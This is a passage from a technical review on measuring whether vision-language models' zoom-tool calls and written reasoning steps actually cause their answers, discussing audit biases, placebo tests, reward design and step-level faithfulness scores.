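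A large group can contribute a lot just because it is large. It is fairer to compare the calibrated runs' contribution with what they would contribute if the gain were spread evenly over all runs. The next table includes HR-Bench-4K, where Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 800 questions.

| Model and benchmark | Calibrated share of runs | Contribution (points) | Contribution if spread evenly |
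|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, V\* | 20.9% | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, V\* | 24.1% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Mini-o3, V\* | 45.0% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HR-Bench-4K | 10.1% | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Mini-o3, HR-Bench-4K | 42.8% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The gains of the two Qwen models are clearly concentrated in the calibrated group. Mini-o3's gain on V\* is hardly concentrated there, since 0.8 points is between one and two questions. On average, the tool raised Mini-o3's accuracy by 7.3 points in the calibrated group, 5.9 on questions where it looked without planning and 5.5 on questions where it called without looking. The 5.9-point gain also suggests that Mini-o3's surplus calls waste computation more than they reduce accuracy. On HR-Bench-4K the gains differ more, at about 8 points for the calibrated group and 2 for calling without looking, so the similar gains on V\* may partly be noise.

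Runs labelled "calling without looking" still contribute to the gain. Wang and colleagues explain that they measure the gap during the run with the tool but take the direct answer from a separate run. A model can be sure of the right answer in the run with the tool and still get the question wrong when it answers directly.

### Changing the thresholds

Since the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.01 are somewhat arbitrary, Wang and colleagues varied them one at a time. Raising the minimum evidence gain from 0.005 to 0.05 removed only one of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs from the calibrated group, so nearly all its calibrated runs must contain a crop with a sizeable effect. The group's contribution stayed at 7.6 points. The same change reduced Mini-o3's calibrated share from 48.7% to 39.3%, or by 18 runs, so many of its calibrated runs had only tiny evidence gains. Removing them barely changed the group's contribution,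 which was 3.5 points at both thresholds.

Moving the saturation threshold between 0.80 and 0.99 changed Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated contribution only from 7.4 to 7.8 points, while Mini-o3's ranged from 2.0 to 3.5 points. At 0.80, Mini-o3's calibrated group had 33.0% of the runs and 36% of the gain, so the gain was hardly concentrated in that group. Wang and colleagues treat this as a boundary case because a crop can still help when the gap is 0.80.

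These checks make it unlikely that the result for Qwen3-VL-8B depends on an arbitrary cutoff. They can't reveal a problem with the group definitions, because every version of the rule uses the same ones.

### A gain built into the groups

Wang and colleagues do not discuss the objections below, which follow from their rule. A run can be calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer. Most runs chosen this way will end with the correct answer, and a group in which every run does so can't show a loss. The calibrated group should therefore make some positive contribution for any tool whose crops affect the answer at all.

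A tool that is useless on average can still appear to greatly benefit the runs that the audit classes as calibrated. For example, a model might get 50 of 100 two-option questions right without the tool. With the tool, each crop pushes the model towards a random option, and the model follows it. If fifty crops push it towards the right answer and fifty towards the wrong one, it again gets 50 right and the gain is zero. Under the audit's rule, the first fifty runs are calibrated. The model gets all of these questions right with the tool but got only about 25 of them right without it, so the group contributes about +25 points. The other fifty runs count as calling without looking and contribute about −25.

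The real data are much less extreme than this example. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6.9 points overall, and its runs labelled "calling without looking" lost almost nothing. But the example shows that a positive contribution from the calibrated group doesn't establish that the tool helps, because the rule would produce a positive contribution even if the tool didn't help.

The condition on the starting gap also favours the calibrated group because it leaves out runs that were saturated from the start and so had little room for a gain. Since accuracy with the tool can't exceed 100%, a gain of 36.2 points means Qwen3-VL-8B got at most 63.8% of its calibrated questions right without the tool. On all the other questions combined, it must have got at least 89% right. Even if the tool's crops never affected the answer, most of the wrong answers that could become right would be on questions the model was unsure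 about.

The label "calling without looking" also covers some runs in which the crop had a strong effect. The rule checks only whether the best crop in a run reached +0.01, so a run whose best crop scored −0.43 gets the same label as one whose crops did nothing. In Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong runs on V\*, the best crop scored −0.43 on average, because the model looked at the crops and they misled it.

At most 17 of the 135 runs in that group can be wrong, so the label may still suit most of them, but the group's contribution is more easily distorted. Suppose crops misled the model in ten of these runs, and it would have got half of those questions right without the tool. Those ten runs would contribute −2.6 points, so the other 125 would have to contribute +2.4 to produce the reported −0.2. A figure near zero can therefore combine real harm from crops with a similarly large gain unrelated to them.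 Putting misled runs in a separate group would show both.

The call limit causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Of 1,528 Mini-o3 runs on V\*, 20 reached the limit, and all 20 were wrong because the model never gave a final answer. The rule never counts such a run as calibrated, so the calibrated group excludes these guaranteed failures.

### What principal stratification adds

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they group patients by something that happens after treatment. *Principal Stratification* (2018), a set of lecture slides, describes a trial with 336 patients on ventilators. Doctors regularly interrupted sedation for half of them, and 58% of this group lived, compared with 39% of the others. Suppose the researchers also want to know whether the treatment affects patients' later mental abilities. They can test only survivors, but comparing the two groups' survivors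 would be misleading. The treated survivors include people who would have died without the treatment and who may have been frailer to begin with.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution in 2002, which they called principal stratification. It divides patients by what would happen to them under both treatments:

- those who would live either way
- those who would die either way
- those who would live only if treated
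- those who would live only if untreated.

The treatment can't change which of these groups a patient belongs to, so a comparison within one group measures a real effect of the treatment. To study mental abilities, the researchers would compare only patients who would live whichever treatment they received. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* notes that assigning people to these groups requires untestable assumptions, because each patient receives only one treatment.

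With a language model, an experimenter can run the same question with and without the tool. The table of flips has the same structure, with questions that are right either way, wrong either way, repaired or broken. The audit also avoids the mistake in the ventilator example, because it compares each group's accuracy with and without the tool on the same questions. If models always gave the same output for the same input, the 36.2 points would be the tool's total effect on those 40 questions, but the choice of questions would still favour a gain, as in the example of the useless tool.

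Random sampling adds another problem, because the label and the result with the tool come from the same run, and chance affects both. If Mini-o3 happens to aim a crop well, the run is more likely both to be labeled calibrated and to end in a correct answer. The direct answer comes from a separate run that doesn't benefit from that crop, so some of the difference would disappear if the experimenter ran the question again. This should matter most for Mini-o3, which ran at a sampling temperature of 1.0, the highest and therefore most random setting in the audit. Qwen3-VL-8B ran at 0.7, and DeepEyes ran at 0, where the output is essentially fixed.

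Finally, the 36.2 points are a total effect, and sorting the runs does not show how much of it is evidence-mediated.

### Better ways to find the source of a gain

A direct check is to apply the same sorting to placebo crops. After the model's first call, the experimenter would return a random crop, measure its evidence gain against other random crops, and then make the model answer. Some of these runs would pass as calibrated by luck, and their contribution would show how much of the original figure the rule can produce without real evidence. If the calibrated group contributed 7.6 points with real crops and 2 with placebo crops, only the other 5.6 would count in favour of the evidence. The real runs would also have to be limited to one call, because a run with several crops has several chances to pass.

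Qwen3-VL-8B's result would probably change little under this test, since random crops barely affected it on average. Mini-o3's result is harder to predict because so many of its calibrated runs are close to the cutoff.

To correct for shared luck, the experimenter could assign each question to a group using one run, then measure its gain in new runs with and without the tool. If the calibrated questions gained 36 points in the original runs and 25 in the new ones, about 11 points of the original gain would have been luck.

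An even simpler method is to group questions by features fixed before the run, such as the size of the relevant object or the type of question. VisualProbe already has easy, medium and hard sets of 141, 268 and 106 questions, which the audit combines in its main results. Separate results for each set could show whether cropping helps mainly on hard questions, and the tool's own success could not affect how the questions were grouped.

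Each question's difficulty for the particular model is another useful feature, as long as it is measured in separate runs without the tool. If an experimenter selects questions that the model got wrong once and uses those same wrong answers as the baseline, any tool will appear to produce a gain. The baseline is 0% by construction, and even a second attempt without the tool would get some of the questions right.

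With any of these groupings, the experimenter would still need placebo crops within each group to show that the real crops caused the gain.

### Dropping a few questions

A gain from few questions may also seem fragile, since removing those questions would remove the gain. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) devised a fast way to approximate which small part of a dataset would change a result most if removed. They overturned findings from several economics papers by removing less than 1% of the data. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

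Model rankings can be even more sensitive. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

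Finding the questions that most influence an accuracy gain takes no special method, because they are the repaired ones. In the 200-question example, removing 12 of them brings the gain to zero. Those 12 are 6% of the benchmark, equal to the gain itself, so removing them adds no information about the size of the effect. That share is also much larger than the 0.003% of votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena.

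Statistical significance is more easily lost. Removing one repaired question raises the exact *p* in the example from 0.036 to 0.052, past the usual threshold of 0.05. With the mid-*p* version, it takes two removals to cross the threshold. This is a good reason to give the threshold little weight and to read the repaired and broken questions individually. With about 13 net flips, a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could noticeably change the result.

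Broderick and colleagues found that this sensitivity arises when an effect is small compared with the variation in the data, and that standard errors do not reveal it. They advise researchers to keep such results but be more careful about applying them to somewhat different populations.

A benchmark's population is its mix of questions. If the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered in calibrated runs made up half as large a share of V\*, and the gain within each group of questions stayed the same, the overall gain would fall from 6.9 points to about 3. The calibrated share on HR-Bench-4K was about half as large, at 10.1%, but the gain was 5.0 points. The calibrated questions there gained somewhat more on average, and runs in which the model never called its tool added another 1.4 points.

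## Where does the rest of the gain come from?

Wang and colleagues tested each finished model with and without the cropping tool. Developers often compare a new tool-using model with the model that training started from, so the gain they measure includes anything the model learned in training, even if it had nothing to do with the tool.

To separate the two, Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested two models at regular intervals during training, each time with and without the tool (*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, 2026). They call the method Measure-Explain-Diagnose.

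### Two scores at every checkpoint

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Ma and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonus for calling the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, of which only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training in cropping. More than 80% of the roughly 15,000 training questions came from the datasets used for Thyme and Mini-o3.

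They saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) every 80 steps for 1,600 steps, making 21 checkpoints per model, including the untrained one. The six benchmarks were V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe.

Let $A_{\text{tool}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{free}}(t)$ be the accuracy at checkpoint *t* with and without the tool, and let $G(t)$ be the difference between them. The improvement with the tool then splits exactly into two parts:

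$$A_{\text{tool}}(t) - A_{\text{tool}}(0) = \underbrace{A_{\text{free}}(t) - A_{\text{free}}(0)}_{\text{tool-free improvement}} + \underbrace{G(t) - G(0)}_{\text{tool-induced change}}$$

The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, from the untrained model to the final checkpoint.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool (%) | 48.4 → 63.4 | 53.0 → 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool (%) | 41.9 → 65.4 | 61.2 → 74.2 |
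| Tool-free improvement (points) | +15.0 | +16.3 |
| Tool-induced change (points) | +8.4 | −3.3 |
| Improvement with the tool (points) | +23.4 | +13.0 |

Scores measured only with the tool overstate how much Qwen2.5-VL gained from learning to zoom. Those scores rose by 23.4 points during training, but 15.0 of those points also appear when the tool is off. Another 6.4 only make up for the untrained model doing worse with the tool than without it. At the end of training, the tool adds 2.0 points.

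Before this training began, using the tool raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by about 8 points. By the end, the gain from the tool was about 5 points, because accuracy without the tool had risen faster than accuracy with it.

Ma and colleagues summarise training in one number, the tool-induced share. They add up the absolute sizes of the tool-induced and tool-free changes over all checkpoints, after scaling the benchmarks so that none dominates, and divide the tool-induced total by the sum of both. The share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.31. The share ignores signs, and Qwen3-VL's tool-induced change was negative. Its tool-free improvement was therefore larger than its whole gain, and the 0.22 doesn't mean that better tool use supplied 22% of that gain.

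The split also does not explain why accuracy without the tool rose. Both models practised with crops during training, and that practice may have taught them to see better unaided. Testing this would require a third model trained on the same questions without a tool.

### Call gain, schema gain, call harm and schema harm

A tool can change an answer even if the model never calls it, because the prompt has to include a description of the tool, called the schema. Ma and colleagues therefore sort the flips by whether the model called the tool.

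In the example with 200 questions, the tool repaired 20 answers and broke 8, for a gain of 6 points. Suppose they divide like this:

| | The model called the tool | The model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 questions: call gain, +7 points | 6 questions: schema gain, +3 points |
| Broken | 5 questions: call harm, −2.5 points | 3 questions: schema harm, −1.5 points |

The four terms add up to the 6 points. Each is also a product of three rates. If the model called the tool on 40 of the 50 questions it got wrong without it, then

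$$\text{call gain} = \underbrace{\frac{50}{200}}_{\text{wrong without the tool}} \times \underbrace{\frac{40}{50}}_{\text{of these, called}} \times \underbrace{\frac{14}{40}}_{\text{of these, repaired}} = 0.07$$

The terms can shrink without any loss of skill. If training halves the number of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, and the other two rates stay the same, the call gain falls from 7 points to 3.5.

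Call gain counts every repaired question on which the model made a call, including those where an irrelevant crop would have worked just as well, so it still differs from the evidence-mediated effect.

In both models, the harm fell steadily during training. This was mainly schema harm for Qwen2.5-VL and call harm for Qwen3-VL. Among questions that a model could answer without the tool, the share of calls that led to a wrong answer fell from 39.8% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.7% to 6.8% for Qwen3-VL. The share of calls that corrected a wrong answer changed little, going from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL, with overlapping 95% intervals for both models. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learn to coexist safely with the tool rather than master it.

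The evidence for reduced harm is strong, but the flat repair rate is harder to interpret. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong without the tool are increasingly the hard ones, so a constant repair rate could hide growing skill. Ma and colleagues checked this in two ways. On the questions each model got wrong at the start, the repair rate rose substantially, but some of those questions had become answerable without the tool. On the questions that stayed wrong without the tool, the rate improved little, but we would expect slow progress there because those questions had resisted training.

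### The remaining repairs often look sensible

Crops can help even when the tool-induced share is small. Ma and colleagues took all 269 questions in the call-gain group at the final checkpoint and asked two PhD students and a model, Gemini-3-Pro, whether the crop had helped. The human and model judges agreed that the crop had helped in 52 of 82 cases for Qwen2.5-VL (63.4%) and in 174 of 187 for Qwen3-VL (93.0%).

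The judges saw the correct answer and the model's full response, and they read only successful cases, which made it easy to see a crop as helpful. Nobody replaced a crop to check whether the answer would change, so the model might have reached the same answer without it, even when the crop was well aimed.

Still, 93% is hard to reconcile with the idea that Qwen3-VL's calls do nothing, and it agrees with the placebo tests, in which the same model's gain depended almost entirely on what the crops showed. Qwen3-VL uses its crops when a question requires them, but it could already do so before Ma and colleagues trained it, and their training mostly improved other things.

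### What the tool's format costs

The handicap that Qwen2.5-VL started with came almost entirely from the prompt. In one test, Ma and colleagues left the tool's description in place but forbade the untrained models to use it:

| Accuracy before training (%) | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No tool in the prompt | 48.4 | 53.0 |
| Tool described but forbidden | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Tool available | 42.2 | 61.2 |

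Qwen3-VL gains 8 points from its tool when compared with the ordinary prompt, and 21 when compared with a prompt that describes the tool but forbids its use. Ma and colleagues prefer the smaller figure because forbidding a tool that the prompt describes puts the model in an artificial situation. The prompt that forbade Thyme and DeepEyesV2 to write code has the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues, whose HotpotQA results appeared earlier, found larger accuracy losses on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They gave the models a calculator and added distracting text to most of the questions.

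| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tool | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Dummy calculator | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Real calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Models scored 21 to 28 points higher with real tool results than with dummy ones, but they all still scored lower than they did without a tool. Zhang and colleagues call this loss a "tool-use tax". Their figures suggest that distracting text is not the main cause, although they present the loss as a weakness in handling such text. On questions with no distracting text, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it, a slightly larger gap than the average over all questions.

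The tax depends heavily on the task. On HotpotQA, the tools lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by only 0.6 points overall. Part of the tax is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to detect when Qwen3-4B was about to answer too early and make it take another step. On held-out GSM8K questions, this raised accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a prompt to reflect after each calculation raised it to 74.9%. The calculator was the same throughout, so a developer who reported only the 24-point rise could easily credit the calculator with a gain that came from the procedure around it.

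In another test, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, below the 90.7% it scored with no tool, and often didn't give the answer the calculator had returned. Some of these failures may be reasonable, since a calculator that returns 42 for "3 × 5" seems broken.

Zhang and colleagues argue that tools add little because they mostly help with questions the model can already solve by written reasoning. They took the questions that a model got right with real tools but wrong with dummy ones and checked how many it could also solve by written reasoning alone. On GSM8K the share was 90% to 95%, but written reasoning solves 85% to 91% of all GSM8K questions, so a random selection would have overlapped almost as much. The HotpotQA result is more informative. GPT-4.1-mini solved 87% of all questions by reasoning alone, but only 32 of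 the 57 (56%) that it got right with real tools and wrong with dummy ones. The search tools therefore helped most where the model's own reasoning was weak, even though the net gain was slightly negative.

### Zooming during training instead of during the run

Crops can also raise accuracy without appearing in any run. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) cropped small regions from pictures, each less than about a tenth of the image, and had large models write and answer questions about each one. They kept a question only if the answers largely agreed. Then they trained a smaller model to answer the same questions from the whole picture, with a box drawn around the region.

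The tests used no box or tool. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B and ZwZ-8B, which Wei and colleagues made from Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Accuracy (%) | V\* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | MME-RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no tool | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, cropping tool | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| ZwZ-8B, no tool | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 69.9 |

ZwZ-8B does better with a single look than the original model does with a tool. The comparison somewhat favors ZwZ-8B, which had extra training on 74,000 questions that the original model didn't have. But it shows that a model can gain this much on these benchmarks without zooming during the run.

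The crops seem to have mattered during training. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 questions, the average over six benchmarks rose from 64.9% to 70.9% when the large models wrote the questions from crops, but only to 66.9% when they wrote them from whole pictures. So the evidence contributed through the model's weights, and tests that swap crops during a run can't detect that contribution.

Wei and colleagues also applied the same kind of training to Qwen3-VL-8B, using the questions that had been used to train DeepEyes and Thyme. Its score on HR-Bench-4K rose from 78.9% to 84.8% with the DeepEyes questions and to 82.8% with Thyme's. The cropping tool had raised it to 82.3%. Training on questions used to teach cropping can therefore help as much as cropping does, so it's plausible that much of the tool-free improvement Ma and colleagues saw didn't depend on the crops either.

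Training can replace a crop because a crop usually just removes clutter from the original picture, without adding information. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes clutter inside the model instead. Partway through processing the picture, its method keeps the parts that the model connects with the question and condenses the rest. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V\* by 9.9 points without training or crops, although the average gain over five models was only 3.1 points.

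Training doesn't remove every need for tools. If software shrinks a large picture before the model receives it, a crop from the original adds detail that the model never had. Wei and colleagues also expect web searches to remain necessary, because training on pictures can't supply a page that the model hasn't read. Even ZwZ-8B still benefits from a good crop. On Wei and colleagues' own benchmark, it scored 58.1% with the whole picture and 73.4% when given the relevant region.

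### Why a correct answer is a weak signal

Wang and colleagues suggest that models can learn to crop and yet ignore the crops because training rewards only correct final answers. Their audit did not test this hypothesis.

The arithmetic of a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why it is plausible. The model attempts a question several times, say eight, and each attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the model according to each attempt's advantage:

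$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four of the eight attempts are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the words of the tool call. If the model read the answer off the crop in one right attempt, but had already guessed the answer and ignored the crop in another, training reinforces both attempts equally. If all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't discourage pointless tool calls.

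*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar argument about written reasoning into a theorem. It assumes that a shortcut predicts the reward so well on the training questions that the real solution adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Under these assumptions, training favours the shortcut. The result depends heavily on them, and the first fails whenever a question can't be answered without the evidence.

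The hypothesis therefore needs a qualification, because rewarding correct answers does reinforce evidence use on questions that the model can answer only by reading the crop. On those questions, attempts that use the crop succeed more often. The reward fails to favor evidence use only where the evidence makes no difference to the result. A model should then learn to use its crops more if more of its training questions require them. The reward also can't be the whole explanation, because the audited models differ too much. Qwen3-VL and Mini-o3 respond strongly to what their crops show, while DeepEyes hardly does.

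The same reward can even discourage tool calls, as *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows for models that solve problems by running code. For example, a model might make one call in two turns in a right attempt, and three calls in four turns in a wrong one. The version of GRPO that the paper studies counts each turn separately, so the mean reward is 2/6. Before scaling, the call in the right attempt gets a credit of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each call in the wrong attempt gets −1/3. The four calls total 2/3 − 3/3 = −1/3, even though half of the attempts were right. Wrong attempts often contain more calls because models tend to retry after a failed call. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems this way, it kept calling its tool about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a version without tools.

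This supports the idea that a reward for the final answer can't separate good calls from bad ones, but it is evidence against such a reward always encouraging empty calls.

A proper test would vary only the reward. Wang and colleagues propose training runs that share the same starting model and data, with one rewarded only for correct answers and another also rewarded for its steps. A third run would be useful, with an equally large bonus for any call, whatever it returns, because any extra reward may change behaviour. The experimenter would then compare all three trained models and the starting model on new questions with placebo crops. If the starting model already ignores its crops, the reward failed to fix the problem rather than causing it. If the hypothesis is right, the model rewarded only for answers will lose less accuracy than the other trained models when the crops are irrelevant,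 even if all three score equally well with real crops.

### Rewarding evidence use

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a tool call based on whether it makes the answer right or wrong. It makes the model answer just before its code runs and again after it has reasoned about the result. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the call's value is the second score minus the first. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one is worth +2, one that turns a right answer into a wrong one is worth −2, and one that does neither is worth 0. If both answers are right, the ordinary reward for a correct answer goes only to the reasoning before the call.

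The resulting model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of its type and 56.5% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On V\*, it scored 89.6% and took 2.3 seconds per question, while the closest competitor took 3.6 seconds.

In one variant, Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference. The model learned to write its answer early, which raised both scores, and it averaged 67.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the full method. Rewarding the difference removes that incentive but may create another, since a model can also increase the difference by doing badly before the call. A model that delayed its reasoning until after the crop arrived would get a higher reward than one that solved the question first, even if the crop contributed nothing.

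The difference is also an apparent gain, with no placebo to subtract. It includes the effects of the call, the returned image and all the reasoning that follows, so a call that helps regardless of what it returns earns full credit. In their main results, Feng and colleagues report accuracy, speed and response length, none of which measures evidence use independently of the reward. Two further scores for the trained model would be much more informative: its accuracy with the tool switched off, and its accuracy with irrelevant crops. They also trained a version on correct answers alone, but they only show how its rewards compare with TACO's during training, where TACO stays ahead.

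*CodeV* (2025) rewards relevant crops as well as correct answers, and penalises "lazy" crops, such as large ones that show nothing useful. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o judges the crops. Even when it correctly approves a crop as relevant, the model may not have used that crop to reach its answer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, CodeV's model averaged 62.5% over the twelve benchmarks, compared with 60.8% for Thyme. Wang and colleagues credit CodeV and DeFacto, a 2025 method that trains with counterfactual images, with exposing unfaithful tool use.

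Ma and colleagues describe visual rationale learning, another method from 2025, as rewarding agreement with human rationales. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting model still makes about one visual call per question, although many of the questions can be answered directly. Training a model to aim its crops better doesn't teach it when it needs one. Similar rewards are used for search agents, for example in information gain-based policy optimisation, a method presented at ICLR in 2026.

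The accuracy figures for TACO and CodeV can't show whether either model uses its evidence more than a model trained only on correct answers. Peng and colleagues, whose training reward does subtract a placebo, come closer to a test. They replaced their model's first crop with a random one, and its score fell by 11 points. This test is at least partly independent of the reward, because it measures answers and the reward used probabilities, although both relied on random crops. Crediting the reward with the 11-point difference would require the same swap on the version trained only on correct answers.

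## Do written reasoning steps cause the answer?

Rewarding a model for correct answers reinforces every word of a successful attempt, including the written reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. The chain is evidence the model writes itself, so a sentence that seems to derive the answer may only repeat an answer the model had already reached.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether written reasoning steps cause the answer by editing the chain of steps before the model answered. They cut some chains short, added mistakes to others, and replaced others with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Filler serves roughly the same purpose as a blank image in tests of image crops. A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found that filler can itself raise accuracy. A chain can therefore help through the extra computation alone, which is a shortcut effect.

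He, Fan and colleagues (2026) later narrowed this finding, arguing in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler can replace a chain only when the model can do the parts of a task in parallel. They also point out a weakness of the editing tests, which is that a drop in accuracy may come from the missing reasoning or from the model's reaction to an odd-looking chain.

### A score for every step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each sentence of a reasoning chain separately. They stop the chain right after that sentence, append "The final result is" and measure the probability the model assigns to $y^*$, the answer it gave after its complete chain. Unlike the evidence gain for crops, this method needs no answer key, because $y^*$ is the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct.

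They take four readings, with the sentence either original or altered and the sentences before it either original or altered. To alter a sentence, they shift its numbers by up to 3 in either direction. If the sentence being scored has no numbers, they delete it. Two differences follow:

$$\text{necessity} = P(y^* \mid \text{earlier steps intact, step intact}) - P(y^* \mid \text{earlier steps intact, step altered})$$

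$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y^* \mid \text{earlier steps altered, step intact}) - P(y^* \mid \text{earlier steps altered, step altered})$$

The True Thinking Score is the average of their sizes, ignoring signs:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\text{necessity}| + |\text{sufficiency}|\right)$$

Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pencils and sells five pencils. A model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 5 = 31", then "Check: 31 + 5 = 36", and answers 31. An experimenter who scores the check might find these probabilities for the answer 31:

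| | Original check | Altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered, now leading to 33 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.25. The check makes little difference when the earlier steps are sound, but when they lead to 33, it often changes the answer back to 31. A test that altered only the check would have missed this effect. If the model didn't use the check, both figures in the second row would be about 0.12, and the score would drop to 0.01.

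Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means the two differences add up to at most one percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Influential steps are rare. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's steps scored above 0.3.

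Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one chain, Nemotron3-Nano verified that an expression simplifies to cot *x*, and altering the check changed its confidence in that answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

Models sometimes fail to use a check that could have corrected their answer. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors, the check was correct, and the model still answered wrongly. As the model processed the check, they shifted its internal activity in the direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At best, this corrected about 51% of the answers, so in those cases the model could have used the check but didn't.

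A step can also score low because, as with single crops, the score misses anything the step contributes through later ones. An early step can therefore score near zero even if the whole solution builds on it. This may partly explain why later steps score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths.

High scores also need careful interpretation. An altered number is a false statement rather than a placebo, so the test partly measures how easily wrong information misleads the model, as with the false detector report discussed earlier.

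### Removing the lowest-scoring half

Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH and had the model answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half largely preserved its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the score ranks steps by how much the model relies on them when reading the chain. But the model might still have needed to write the low-scoring steps to solve the problems, since the remaining steps may well state the answer.

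A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains with the lowest-scoring half removed, then had it write chains for new problems. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. That is a reduction of a third, to about 67% of the original length, although they report it as a 66% reduction. Training on chains that were concise from the start gave a similar length, 496 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. The model could therefore write about a third less without losing accuracy, as long as the training removed the right parts.

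### Genuine, scaffolding and decorative reasoning

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses a simpler test that needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. The researchers delete one sentence from a finished chain, give the model the question and the remaining sentences, and check whether its answer changes. Necessity in this test is the percentage of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also compare the model's accuracy after written reasoning with its accuracy when it must answer immediately.

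Two cut-offs then define three kinds of reasoning:

- Reasoning is genuine if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and necessity is above 20%.
- It is scaffolding if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points but necessity is 20% or less.
- It is decorative if it raises accuracy by 20 points or less and necessity is 20% or less.

Basu and Chakraborty classified seven of 22 combinations of model and task as genuine, six as scaffolding and nine as decorative. The table gives their examples.

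| Label | Model | Task | Accuracy gain (points) | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | MiniMax-M2.5 | Sentiment of reviews | +69 | 37% |
| Genuine | Nemotron-Ultra | Arithmetic word problems | +43 | 89% |
| Genuine | Kimi-K2.5 | Topics of news stories | +52 | 39% |
| Scaffolding | Kimi-K2.5 | Arithmetic word problems | +94 | 1% |
| Scaffolding | GPT-OSS-120B | Medical questions | +76 | 1% |
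| Scaffolding | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Arithmetic word problems | +55 | 4% |
| Decorative | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sentiment of reviews | −1 | 11% |
| Decorative | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sentiment of reviews | −5 | 15% |
| Decorative | GPT-OSS-120B | Sentiment of reviews | +6 | 0.3% |

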